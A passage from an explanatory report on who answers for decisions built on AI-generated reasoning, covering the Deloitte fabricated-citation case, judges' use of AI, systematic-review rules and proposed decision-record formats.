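They also had their own knowledge of the company. According to Mondaq's *Breach of financial reporting obligations and duties of care and diligence*, directors have to check that the accounts are consistent with what they know and do not omit important matters they know or should know about. This is one of the few checks that can catch an omission, because the director doesn't rely on the document to find out what is missing from it. It works only if she learned about the company in other ways, such as visiting its sites and talking to its staff. A director who has read nothing but AI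 summaries for two years would have little to compare the accounts with.

### Named managers in British finance

Reliance rules are applied after a decision has gone wrong, whereas the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime establishes in advance who will have to answer for it. The regime covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. Each senior manager has a statement of the part of the business they are responsible for. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the manager must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that this part is effectively controlled and follows the regulator's rules.

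The duty doesn't require the manager to read everything. Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarise 20,000 customer complaints a year, and staff decide each complaint mainly from the summary. The manager in charge could have somebody compare 200 summaries with the original complaints. If 10 of them omit an important fact, the error rate is about 5 per cent, or 1,000 complaints a year, though with a sample this small the true number could be from about 500 to 1,800. She then has to do something about the errors, but she also has evidence to show the regulator, whereas a manager who never checked could say only that she knew of no problem.

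This suits AI better than a duty to know the reasons for each decision, because error rates are easier to establish than the cause of a single output. But a customer whose complaint was among the 1,000 may still get no explanation. The regime also doesn't fully solve the problem of many hands. Addleshaw Goddard note that one of the first difficulties is working out which senior managers are responsible for a firm's AI, since many people may be involved. The heads of technology, complaints and risk could each reasonably believe one of the others checks the summaries.

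The main uncertainty is how much checking counts as reasonable. The House of Commons Treasury Committee addressed this in a January 2026 report that criticised the regulators' "wait-and-see" approach to AI, which more than three quarters of British financial firms were by then using. According to JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*, the committee wanted the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

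The FCA had told the committee that the regime could already deal with AI. David Geale, one of its executive directors, said that senior managers should show they understood and controlled the risks in their areas, and that this did not require a new senior manager role (Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*). The regulators' responses to the report came out on 16 April (UK Parliament's *AI in financial services*, 2025). In its response, the FCA pointed to its 2024 AI Update, which explains how the existing rules apply, and to a year of discussions with firms about matters such as the accuracy of different models (Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

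Geale is probably right that a new role is unnecessary, because a head of AI would know less than the head of complaints about which facts matter in a complaint. The committee's request is still reasonable. Managers can know that the existing duty applies without knowing whether checking 200 summaries out of 20,000 is enough, or whether the checkers have to look for omissions as well as mistakes.

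### How Deloitte's report acquired false references

Organisations also buy reasoning from advisers. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review whether the Targeted Compliance Framework followed the law. The framework is a largely automated system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions for their benefits.

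In the corrected version of its final report, *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), Deloitte says it found no consistent link between the law and more than 370 rules in the software. Staff had to reverse-engineer the system to find out how it had handled a particular person's case. Deloitte concluded that nobody could reliably document the legal and factual basis of penalties the system had imposed.

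The first version of the Deloitte report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that did not exist. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed a book attributed to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. He told the Associated Press that he knew at once that the book was either invented by AI or "the world's best kept secret", according to The Independent's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*.

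Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The client had agreed that Deloitte could use a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse the system's code. Just before issuing the report, the team also used generative AI for two tasks that it regarded as part of publishing:

- It gave the AI a summary of a court case and asked for a shorter one.
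- It gave the AI a list of sources and the draft citations, and asked it to complete the citations in line with a style guide.

The request to "complete" the citations was risky. If a title or page number was missing from both the draft and the source list, a language model would be likely to supply one that looked right. A careful assistant given the same instruction would have looked up the source or left a gap.

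The court case concerned an automated demand for the repayment of welfare benefits. The report quoted the judge, whose name it misspelled, as saying that the government can't reduce people's entitlements on an assumption "unsupported by evidence". A journalist from the Australian Financial Review pointed out that the judge's orders contained neither this quotation nor the numbered paragraphs the report cited. Deloitte did not say exactly how the quotation arose, but the instruction to shorten the summary seems the most likely cause. Rudge considered the quotation worse than the false references, because it misstated the law in what was effectively a legal compliance audit.

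Deloitte wrote in the same letter that staff had reviewed the AI's output in line with their training, and had corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later Joanne Gorton, the chief executive of Deloitte's Australian firm, apologised to the client because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both statements could be true if the review was too superficial to meet Deloitte's own standards. But the remedies differ, since a firm needs a better procedure if its staff followed the existing one, and needs to find out why if they ignored it.

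The client also had a chance to find the errors. Three days before the final report, an official emailed Deloitte a list of nine broken links in the footnotes and three faults in the page numbering, according to emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). The official had evidently tried the links, but that check would not catch a made-up book cited without one. After the journalist's questions, the department checked each reference and marked several "Unable to find". It could have done this in July, although a client paying for expert advice doesn't expect to have to.

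### What the replacement references reveal

Deloitte at first played down the problem. In a press statement drafted on 22 August, it claimed that a few titles "did not fully match the corresponding sources". It asked the client to approve the statement, but the official replied that she could not. The same day, Deloitte assured the client that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist asked about the judge's quotation.

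The list of corrections Deloitte sent to the client provides a test of its explanation. If the AI had only garbled the details, each false reference should correspond to a real source on the same point.

| Reference in the first version | Deloitte's replacement | Could it be a garbled version? |
|---|---|---|
| An article by Terry Carney, 2024 | An article by Carney in the same issue of the same journal, under a different title | Yes |
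| A book by Lisa Burton Crawford, 2021, cited six times | One chapter by Crawford and two colleagues, from the same publisher and year | Partly |
| Another book by Crawford, 2021 | A book that she co-edited, 2020 | Partly |
| An article by Carolyn Adams on social security, 2012 | An article by Adams on the structure of the information commissioner's office, 2014, and an article by two other people, 2008 | Hardly |

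The six references to Crawford's supposed book gave page numbers from 45 to 125. These can hardly have come from one chapter, and Deloitte's replacements have no page numbers. The article by Adams is on another subject, and Deloitte introduced it with "Cf", which marks a source for comparison rather than direct support. In this case, Deloitte seems to have found a new source for a claim it had already made.

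Rudge said that, in the corrected report, Deloitte had replaced single false references with five or more real ones, which suggested that the original claim "wasn't based on any one particular evidentiary source" (Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*). The reference list as a whole shrank from 141 works to 127, according to Jacobs in *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund*.

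Deloitte and the department both say that the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations. This is plausible for the findings about the software, which the reviewers based largely on interviews, internal documents and the code. Rudge replies that nobody can trust recommendations with such a flawed foundation. This goes too far for the report as a whole, but he has a good point about the passages that relied on academic work. If Deloitte could replace or delete the references without changing a conclusion, the references had probably contributed little to that conclusion. Rudge said the report used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy", cited but not read.

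The journalist objected, for example, that Carney's article argued against rigid conditions for benefits, although Deloitte had cited it for a recommendation about the design of the software. Deloitte called the objection misguided and replied that a modular system would allow the flexibility that Carney wanted. Deloitte's argument may be a good one, but a reader would have assumed from the footnote that it was Carney's.

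A company board that had relied on such a report would probably have had a defence under a rule like Delaware's, at least until the errors came out. Deloitte is an established firm, and reviewing systems is part of its business. The defence would be weaker on legal questions, because Deloitte states in the report that it was not engaged to give legal advice or interpret the law. Deloitte also states that it did not independently verify outside sources unless noted, so a client may be relying on evidence that its adviser has declined to vouch for. The client can protect itself by reading these clauses and checking whatever they exclude, but then it has to do some of the work it paid for.

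### What Deloitte told its client about AI

Deloitte's client knew that AI had analysed the code but not that AI had completed the citations. In a letter of 8 September, Deputy Secretary Tania Rishniw objected to Deloitte's claim that it had told her department what caused the errors. She wrote that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references but had "at no point" attributed them to generative AI. Deloitte had also acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about the use of AI. The letter is in another set of documents from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025).

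The corrected report did not clear this up. The only addition about AI in Deloitte's list of changes was a note on the agreed tool for analysing code. Some readers, including Jacobs, then blamed that tool for the false references, which contradicts Deloitte's letter to the Department of Finance. Rudge accused Deloitte of failing to disclose its use of AI in a core analytical task. The client had agreed to that use, though the public had not known about it.

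Deloitte's published disclosure described a use of AI that does not explain the errors. A useful disclosure would have to identify the passages the AI worked on and include the instruction it received. A footnote identifies the evidence for a statement, so a model that fills in a missing source helps select the evidence. Deloitte's staff may not have thought to disclose the use of AI on footnotes because formatting them seems clerical.

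The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations added to the confusion when it replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections" without specifying in its notice what was wrong (*Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, 2025).

### The refund and other penalties

Rishniw asked Deloitte to refund the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, because it was due only if the report met professional standards, and Deloitte did so. The refund was 22 per cent of the total fee of about A$440,000. CFO Dive converts the refund to US$63,000. The figure of US$290,000 in many reports, including one by Fortune (2025), is the whole fee in US dollars, not the refund.

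Senators also questioned officials about the report. The Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025) lists the commissioning of Deloitte and the use of AI among the topics of a hearing on 9 October. A press release from the Australian Greens, who are critics of Deloitte, describes another hearing on 8 October. According to *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the Department of Finance said there that it had learned of the errors from the media, and called Deloitte's conduct "troubling" but not unethical. By December the government was reviewing whether Deloitte should remain an approved supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

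In November 2025 similar errors came to light in a report that Deloitte's Canadian firm had written for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The report credited Gail Tomblin Murphy, an adjunct professor of nursing, with a paper that "does not exist". Deloitte Canada told Fortune (2025) that AI had not written the report and had only supported "a small number of research citations". It stood by its recommendations and promised to correct the references. This response was much like the Australian one.

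Western Australia reacted more severely in 2026, after errors in a Deloitte report on merging three universities. The state suspended Deloitte from most government work for three months and demanded that it repay the full fee of A$166,000, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. Deloitte had not yet repaid the fee when the state announced the suspension.

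Deloitte did disclose in this report that generative AI had helped to gather research, summarise information and proofread, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which draws on The Guardian's investigation. The report still contained false references and some wrong totals. For one of the mergers, it listed costs of A$514 million and A$145 million but gave a total of A$399 million instead of A$659 million. Anyone checking the addition could have found the wrong totals. It isn't known whether AI caused them, and the state was told that they did not affect the modelling.

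Governments could require suppliers by contract to disclose their use of AI. In the Australian case, the client could have demanded a check of the citations if it had known how Deloitte produced them. With a disclosure clause, it could also have claimed a breach of contract instead of a breach of Deloitte's internal policy. But a general statement like the one in the universities report gives the client little idea of where to look. A supplier may even feel safer after making one, since it has warned the client. Also requiring the supplier to confirm that a named person had opened every cited source would do more to prevent false references, though it would make the report more expensive.

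Refunds and suspensions penalise the firm as a whole. Gorton wrote that Deloitte was taking "appropriate actions" under its internal policies, but did not say whether these concerned any particular person. When South Africa's government withdrew a draft policy on AI, the minister promised consequences for the people who had drafted it and those who had checked its quality. A government can do this more easily with its own staff than with a supplier's. Including the checkers is sensible, because a person who only drafts can expect somebody else to look for mistakes. Holding them responsible would be unfair, though, if they had been given too little time or told to look only at the formatting.

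In the Australian case, Deloitte's team selected most of the evidence, and AI invented or altered some of the references. The team decided how much weight the evidence deserved, apart from any part the code-analysis tool played in its own area. Deloitte issued the report as a firm. Its reviewers or the client could have checked each reference in minutes, although neither had reason to expect that whole books would be invented. Deloitte had to answer to its client and the Department of Finance, and officials had to answer to senators. The team members have not had to account for their work in public.

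## Systematic reviewers and judges who use AI

The format of a consultant's report did not make it hard for Deloitte's staff to replace or delete references without changing a conclusion. Systematic reviewers and judges have stricter rules for showing how evidence led to a conclusion. A systematic review gathers and weighs all the studies on one question by a method fixed in advance, and judges have to give reasons that the losing side can challenge. People in both professions now use AI for part of this work.

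### How a systematic review records its choices

Suppose a team wants to know whether exercise classes prevent falls among older people. It first publishes a protocol that sets out the question, the types of study it will include and the method for combining their results. If the team later excludes a type of study that the protocol allowed, readers can see the change and ask for a reason.

The team then searches several databases and records the exact search terms and dates, so that other people can repeat the search. Two people independently compare each title and abstract with the criteria, and then do the same with the full text of whatever remains. They settle disagreements by discussion or ask a third person. A flow diagram, usually in the format of a reporting standard called PRISMA, accounts for every record. With invented numbers, it would contain these figures:

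| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Found in the databases | 6,200 |
| Removed as duplicates | 1,200 |
| Screened by title and abstract | 5,000 |
| Excluded at that stage | 4,750 |
| Read in full | 250 |
| Excluded after reading (70 wrong age group, 50 no comparison group, 30 did not count falls) | 150 |
| Included | 100 |

Readers can also check the weighting. In a typical calculation, each study's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, a measure of how uncertain its result is. If one trial found 6 fewer falls per 100 people with a standard error of 1, and another found 2 fewer with a standard error of 2, their weights are 1 and ¼. The weighted average is (1 × 6 + ¼ × 2) ÷ 1¼, or 5.2 fewer falls per 100 people.

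Finally, the team uses a system called GRADE to rate its certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. The team lowers the rating if, for example, the trials were badly run, contradicted each other or studied people unlike those in the question, and states why. Two teams may still rate the same evidence differently, but a reader can see which judgement they disagree about.

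Review teams document their decisions least in the first round of screening. They usually give individual reasons only for the studies they rejected after reading them in full, so a researcher whose trial was among the 4,750 would learn only that somebody had excluded it. The first round is also the most tedious stage and the obvious one to hand to AI.

### The joint position on AI

In October 2025, four organisations agreed on rules for using AI in systematic reviews. They are Cochrane and JBI, which work on health care, the Campbell Collaboration, which covers social policy, and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) lets review authors use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity. They remain accountable for the review's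 content, methods and findings, including the decision to use AI and the effects of that decision.

The statement supports a longer set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), which also covers the duties of software developers, publishers and specialists in review methods. Nine of the statement's thirteen authors helped write RAISE, so the statement is not an independent endorsement.

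Review authors have to declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible, how biased it is or how certain the evidence is. They generally don't have to declare help with spelling, grammar or structure. They should report:

- the tool's name and version, and the date they used it;
- what they used it for and which parts of the review it affected;
- why its use was justified, with evidence of how well it performs;
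- any interest they have in the tool, and who funded it;
- its limitations and their possible effect on the review.

Where practical, they should also publish their prompts and the tool's outputs, and describe how they verified the outputs.

These rules would probably have covered the footnotes in the Deloitte report, because Flemyng and colleagues list extracting bibliographic data among the uses of AI that authors should declare.

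Authors should justify using AI while they are writing the protocol, and the statement includes a template for this. At that stage they don't know which studies the tool will select, so they can't choose a tool for the results it gives. They can rely on published evaluations, preferably from reviews on similar subjects, or run their own pilot. A tool tested only on English-language studies, for instance, may do worse on studies in other languages.

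Flemyng and colleagues set no minimum standard of performance. In a lecture, Flemyng advised reviewers to decide what is acceptable from the likely impact of errors and the degree of human oversight. This makes sense, because a missed study matters more in a review of a drug's fatal side effects than in a first survey of a field. But authors and editors will have to argue about each case. The organisations publish the reviews, so they can presumably reject a review if its authors can't justify the tool.

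### Which studies a tool misses

Evaluations of screening tools usually report sensitivity, the share of relevant studies that the tool keeps, and specificity, the share of irrelevant ones that it rejects. Suppose a tool with 96 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity screens the 5,000 records on exercise classes, of which 100 are relevant. It keeps 96 relevant records and 490 irrelevant ones, so the team has 586 left to check instead of 5,000. The other four relevant studies are among the 4,414 rejected records.

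Whether the four missed trials matter depends on which trials they are. Suppose the 96 trials the tool found had 100 participants each and showed an average of 5 fewer falls per 100 people, while the four it missed showed no effect. If those four also had 100 participants each, the correct average is 4.8 and the team has lost very little. If they had 2,400 each, they contain half of all the participants, and the correct average is about 2.5. The four could also be the only trials that recorded injuries during the classes.

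The team can't easily find the missing studies by checking a sample. If it reads 500 of the 4,414 rejected records, it has a 62 per cent chance of finding none of the four. Testing the tool on records that people have already sorted would work better, but a tool that found 96 of 100 known studies could still have a true sensitivity of about 90 to 99 per cent.

People also miss studies. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that a single person screening abstracts has a 13 per cent risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. They suggest using AI as a second reviewer where a team can afford only one person. If the person misses 13 of 100 relevant studies and the tool misses 4, a team that keeps every study either one selected will lose at most 4, and probably one or none if their errors are unrelated. The gain is smaller if both miss the same studies because the abstracts are badly written.

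On these figures, the tool would also beat the person if it worked alone. But *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, a position statement from a Cochrane methods group, tells authors not to fully automate any step of a review, because this risks errors, bias and a lack of transparency. The statement covers rapid reviews, which teams complete quickly by simplifying the usual method. One reason to keep the ban, even if a tool misses fewer studies than people do, is that a popular tool could miss the same kind of study in hundreds of reviews, whereas different people are more likely to make different mistakes.

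### A tax judge who disclosed his use of AI

In August 2025 the British judge Christopher McNall disclosed in a published decision that he had used AI. It appears to be the first such decision published in the UK, according to Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling*. The case consisted of eleven appeals about offshore trusts, with about £15 million of tax at stake. McNall had to decide whether the tax authority, HMRC, should hand over more documents to the taxpayers.

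McNall (2025) explains in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* why he considered this matter suitable for AI. It was a separate procedural question, and both sides had agreed that he could decide it without a hearing. Their arguments were all in writing. He had heard no evidence and did not have to decide whether anybody was honest.

McNall used AI mainly to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use AI for legal research, and he wrote that he had weighed the arguments entirely by himself. He added, "I am the decision-maker, and I am responsible for this material."

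McNall does not explain how he checked the summaries for omissions, but he lists only five written submissions with their enclosures, a manageable amount to read. The two sides also wrote those submissions themselves, so either would have noticed if he had overlooked an important argument and could have asked for permission to appeal, a chance that asylum applicants do not have.

McNall's reasons are also specific enough to check. He ordered HMRC to search again partly because the taxpayers had eight documents from 2002 that were not on HMRC's list. He refused their request for HMRC's internal papers because these were unlikely to help establish the facts and might include confidential exchanges with other countries. HMRC or the taxpayers could dispute these reasons without knowing what the AI had produced.

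McNall cites a higher tribunal's principle that a fair reading of a decision must show that the judge exercised independent judgement. This safeguard is weaker than it used to be, because a language model can write text that seems to weigh both sides. His account of how he used AI is therefore useful, although judges do not generally have to describe their preparatory work.

In January 2026 the same tribunal criticised a taxpayer's representatives for using AI summaries without checking them. According to the law firm CMS, the five earlier cases they cited were irrelevant, and the summaries described them wrongly or misleadingly. The judge had to look up each case to discover the mistake, whereas both sides already knew the documents McNall had summarised well.

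### Two withdrawn orders in the United States

A month before McNall's decision, two American federal judges had withdrawn orders containing errors that came from AI. One of them, Julien Neals in New Jersey, had issued an opinion in a securities case against CorMedix. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him and listed the defence lawyers' complaints, which included quotations the defendants said they had never made, quotations missing from the decisions cited and wrong outcomes for earlier cases (Grassley, 2025). Neals (2025) replied that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone. This broke both the judge's own rules and the law school's.

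The other judge, Henry Wingate, had temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against DEI programmes in public schools and colleges. His order of 20 July 2025 named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and attributed to the law four phrases it did not contain. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the order also cited statements by four people who did not appear in the case file. In his own letter, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the case file.

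That task closely resembles McNall's use of AI, so the choice of task can't explain the different results. McNall checked the summaries before he signed. Both American judges blamed human error, writing that somebody had published an early draft before it had gone through their usual reviews.

This explains how the first versions were issued, but Wingate's corrected order still cited a case that did not exist. According to Robinson, the news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned that citation in July 2025. Either nobody reviewed the corrected order properly or whoever reviewed it missed the citation.

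Both judges removed the flawed versions from public view so that nobody would rely on them in later cases. They could have achieved this by marking the orders as withdrawn and leaving them up. Mississippi asked Wingate to restore the original, but he refused and called the errors "clerical". He says the court's office keeps a copy and that the public record noted the replacement. The appeals court could consult the original because the state's lawyers had attached it to a motion. Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the appeal decision, described this as lucky.

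At the appeal hearing, a judge asked whether the court could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. It is hard to see how anyone could tell from the text of an order. The Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) quotes Smith's more practical objection that Wingate had deleted the false facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. A forum can ask for that explanation without establishing what influenced the judge or the AI.

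On 22 October 2026 the appeals court set aside Wingate's later injunction against the law and gave the case to another judge. AI was only part of the reason; Smith also found that Wingate had misread the law. Smith suggested that "perhaps" an AI agent had done the legal analysis, but Wingate had acknowledged only that the clerk used AI on the first draft. A second judge joined the opinion, and a third agreed only with its final paragraph, which stated the outcome.

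The court did not punish Wingate or decide whether the law was constitutional. The law's challengers lost their injunction, although they had not made the errors that led to the change of judge. The blocked parts of the law could take effect unless the challengers won a rehearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026).

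### Rules for judges

The American federal courts issued interim guidance eleven days after Wingate's first order. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the guidance warns judges against delegating decisions to AI and advises extreme caution with new legal questions. Under the guidance, judges and their staff should independently verify everything AI produces and consider whether to disclose its use. It reminds those who use AI and those who approve its use that they are accountable for the work.

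These are recommendations, and each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). British judges have had shared guidance since December 2023. The April 2025 edition, which McNall followed, told them to use a version of Microsoft's Copilot that keeps their data private.

After the mistakes, Neals put his ban on generative AI for research and drafting into writing. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case. The printing rule takes little effort and suits the problem, because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist. It also gives the judge the source to read, but it won't reveal an important case that the draft left out.

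A ban is harder to maintain, since ordinary legal research tools now include AI. Neals himself distinguishes these tools from using AI to draft text. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a random sample of 502 federal judges and received 112 replies. Over 60 per cent of those who replied had used AI for their work at least once, and 22.4 per cent used it weekly or daily, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). The true shares may be lower if judges interested in AI were more likely to reply.

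Judges and their staff most often used AI for legal research, which McNall avoided and Neals prohibits. Judges as well as junior staff make mistakes with it. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a state judge in Oklahoma told an investigator he had used ChatGPT for research himself and had drafted an order citing two non-existent cases.

### What managers could adopt

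A full systematic review can take a year or more, while a manager may have a few days and no protocol. Rapid reviews are a closer model. Rapid reviewers accept shortcuts but are still not allowed to leave a whole step to AI. The manager's colleague did so with the search for evidence on the fire-door contract.

Before anybody runs the model, the manager could write a very short protocol listing the facts that would make her refuse to renew. If "skipped a mandatory check" is on the list, she has a specific fact to look for in the file, and an instruction that leans towards one answer is less likely to determine her decision. She may read something that changes the question. Review teams have the same problem, and they may amend a protocol if they record and explain the change.

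She could also adapt the flow diagram. Suppose the 400 documents consist of 240 invoices, 90 emails, 40 complaints, 24 inspection reports and 6 pieces of legal advice. If the software can list the documents that reached the model, and the list contains only 23 inspection reports, she can identify the missing one and read it. She doesn't need a reason for each of the other exclusions. She would still have to check the facts on her own list, because the count won't show whether the model ignored a report it received.

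McNall's reasons for using AI could help managers choose suitable tasks. Choosing between two ten-page proposals would be suitable, because the manager can read both and each bidder can object if she misrepresents its case. Deciding a grievance against an employee would not be, because the decision may depend on whom she believes.

The opposition that judges and reviewers face would be harder to reproduce. The state's lawyers pointed out Wingate's errors two days after his order, and other researchers can repeat a published search. Nobody outside the university is likely to examine the page on fire doors unless there is a fire. Before she signs, the manager could show it to somebody with a reason to object, such as the staff who had complained about the firm. They may also know about the skipped checks even if they haven't read the inspection report.

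The five questions can be answered in both cases. Review authors select and weight the evidence under criteria they have published, with AI's help if they can justify it, and sign the result. They answer to editors and other researchers, who can check their work. In the tax case, the two sides supplied the evidence, AI summarised it, and McNall weighed it and signed the decision. Both sides could compare the decision with their own submissions, and McNall would answer to a higher tribunal if either appealed.

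In the American cases, an intern and a clerk let AI supply some of the evidence, and the orders went out in the judges' names. It is unclear how much either judge weighed the evidence in the first versions. The staff could have looked up the citations before the drafts were published. Both judges had to explain themselves to a senator through the courts' administrative office. An appeals court also examined Wingate's reasoning and took the case away from him. The intern and the clerk answered to their judges in private.

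## Proposed routines for approving and recording AI-assisted decisions

A manager deciding on a contract has no published protocol and usually no opposing side, so her organisation has to design its own routine for approving AI-written reasons. In 2026, three writers made proposals about what an analysis must still contain when it reaches the approver, how much of the thinking she has to do herself, and what the organisation should store. None of them reports a trial on real management decisions.

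### Caveats that disappear on the way up

In an example from Hill, an analyst writes that Option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available, and that confidence is moderate. This later becomes "analysis identifies Option A as optimal". Hill calls this qualification attrition, the loss of assumptions, uncertainty and dissent as people and systems pass an analysis on.

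Caveats can get lost even when everyone involved does a reasonable job. Suppose the analysis passes through four people and each keeps a given caveat nine times out of ten. The caveat then reaches the approver about 66 per cent of the time. If the recommendation depends on three such caveats, and each is lost independently of the others, all three reach the approver only 28 per cent of the time.

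A short paper can keep the two conditions that matter and make them easier to find than they would be in a long one. Hill uses the term "formation–authorisation gap" for the difference between the grounds a sound decision needs and those the approver can find, understand and challenge. A good explanation from an AI system doesn't close this gap if a colleague later deletes the reservations. The gap may be small even with an opaque system if the approver has good test results and a clear statement of the system's limits.

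Hill proposes four duties, which different people can carry out:

- Boundary setting means deciding what staff may use AI for, under which assumptions, and when they must stop or refer the matter upwards. It fails if, for example, staff start using an approved summarising tool to verify facts.
- Interpretive challenge means testing how somebody has framed the problem and what they have left out.
- Reliance calibration means giving each human or AI contribution the weight that the evidence of its competence on that task deserves.
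- Authorisation with answerability means that the person who approves can see the reasons and doubts, can change or refuse the decision, and answers for it to a forum.

Interpretive challenge is difficult because three AI summaries that agree may share a mistaken premise, and a model's argument for the opposite case may still depend on the same sources. Hill suggests looking for evidence from day-to-day operations, the people affected or someone who has analysed the problem independently.

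An executive needs to know the premises that affect the decision, the unresolved limitations and who can intervene. Hill does not expect the executive to reconstruct every operation of the model, which would not be feasible and might not be informative. For option A, the executive has to know about the demand level and the supplier, but not how the model generated the wording.

The theory has not been tested against data. Hill suggests testing it by comparing successive drafts of a recommendation to see which caveats survive, then asking the approvers to name the recommendation's main grounds and reservations. An organisation could try this on its last ten board papers. The comparison should include papers that people summarised without AI. If missing caveats did not make decisions riskier after researchers had allowed for the quality of the analysis, the theory would add little to what is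 already known.

### Whether anybody has done the thinking

An approver can receive every caveat without thinking about any of them. In *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) argues that naming a decision-maker is not enough, because somebody must also have done the evaluative work. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Walton runs a company that builds AI systems for small businesses.

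In the paper's main example, a recruiter receives a shortlist from a system that predicts which applicants will be "high performers". She can override it at any point, and the firm can name her as the person who decided. But nobody at the firm has decided what high performance should mean for this job. The definition came from the software and the firm's old hiring data, and the recruiter accepted it. Walton calls this an answerability gap, because many people could be blamed but none of them made the judgement they would be blamed for.

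According to Walton, somebody has to exercise judgement at five points:

1. the purpose the system serves;
2. the standards for a good output;
3. the checking of each output;
4. the moment when an output becomes an action;
5. the final version that somebody stands behind.

An organisation or profession can settle the first two in advance, but the other three arise with each decision. A doctor who uses AI to draft a clinical note can satisfy all five without writing it herself. Her profession has set the purpose and standards, which she adopted when she joined it. She compares the draft with what happened in the consultation, corrects it and signs it.

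This test is stricter than requiring someone to be able to answer questions afterwards. A recruiter who could defend the definition of a high performer would still fail it if nobody had chosen that definition for the job. The test can be too strict. Walton also applies it to a system that sorts customers' help requests by an undisputed definition of urgency, and it is hard to see what the customers lose if no one has consciously adopted that definition.

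The test is more useful where people reasonably disagree about the aim, as they do in hiring. An auditor can ask for criteria that the organisation wrote down before it saw the output, even though she can't observe whether somebody exercised judgement.

In 2020 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute. The guidance divides the work of explaining AI decisions among several roles. A product manager sets the requirements for the system, including what it must be able to explain. The development team chooses the data and builds the model to meet those requirements. An implementer uses the output to make decisions, compliance staff check that the arrangement follows the rules, and senior managers have overall responsibility.

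The guidance covers decisions about individuals, so it would not govern a contract with a catering firm. But its division of roles would help in the hiring example, because the product manager would be responsible for defining a high performer, not the recruiter, who is only an implementer. An organisation that buys its system must still make sure it can explain the decisions.

### What goes into a decision record

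To answer later questions about a decision, an organisation needs a decision record, which stores that decision's inputs, prompts, outputs, human changes and reasons. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, proposes a standard format for recording automated decisions such as fraud checks. He reviewed more than 25 existing formats and found none that covered all four of the elements he was looking for, which were the model, the rules, the links between systems and the human intervention.

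His format has six groups of fields. The last column applies them to the choice of a supplier.

| Group | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Inputs, their sources and versions, and what triggered the decision | The bids and inspection reports |
| Logic | The rules or model, the output and any alternatives | The model's name and its recommendation |
| Boundary | Other systems or decisions that contributed | An earlier credit check |
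| Quality | Confidence, missing or old data, and level of risk | The model received 52 of 60 documents |
| Human override | Whether a person changed the output, and who, when and why | The director chose another bidder |
| Time | Date, sequence number, protection against tampering and storage period | Approved on 4 May |

The record of every decision must include ten fields, among them the output, the time and whether a person overrode the system. Organisations can keep a light record for routine decisions and a full record for high-stakes ones.

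Each record is protected against tampering by a hash, a short code that software computes from the record's contents. Each record also includes the previous record's hash, so the hashes no longer match if somebody changes an old entry. Corrections go into a new record linked to the old one. Somebody who controlled the whole log could recompute all the hashes, so it would be sensible to regularly give the latest one to an outsider, such as the auditor.

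The format needs additions before it suits AI-written reasons. It has no separate fields for the instruction to a language model or for the documents that the search left out, although either can determine the result. By default, it also stores personal information as a hash. A hash can prove that a document has not changed, but nobody can read the document from it, so the organisation also has to keep the original.

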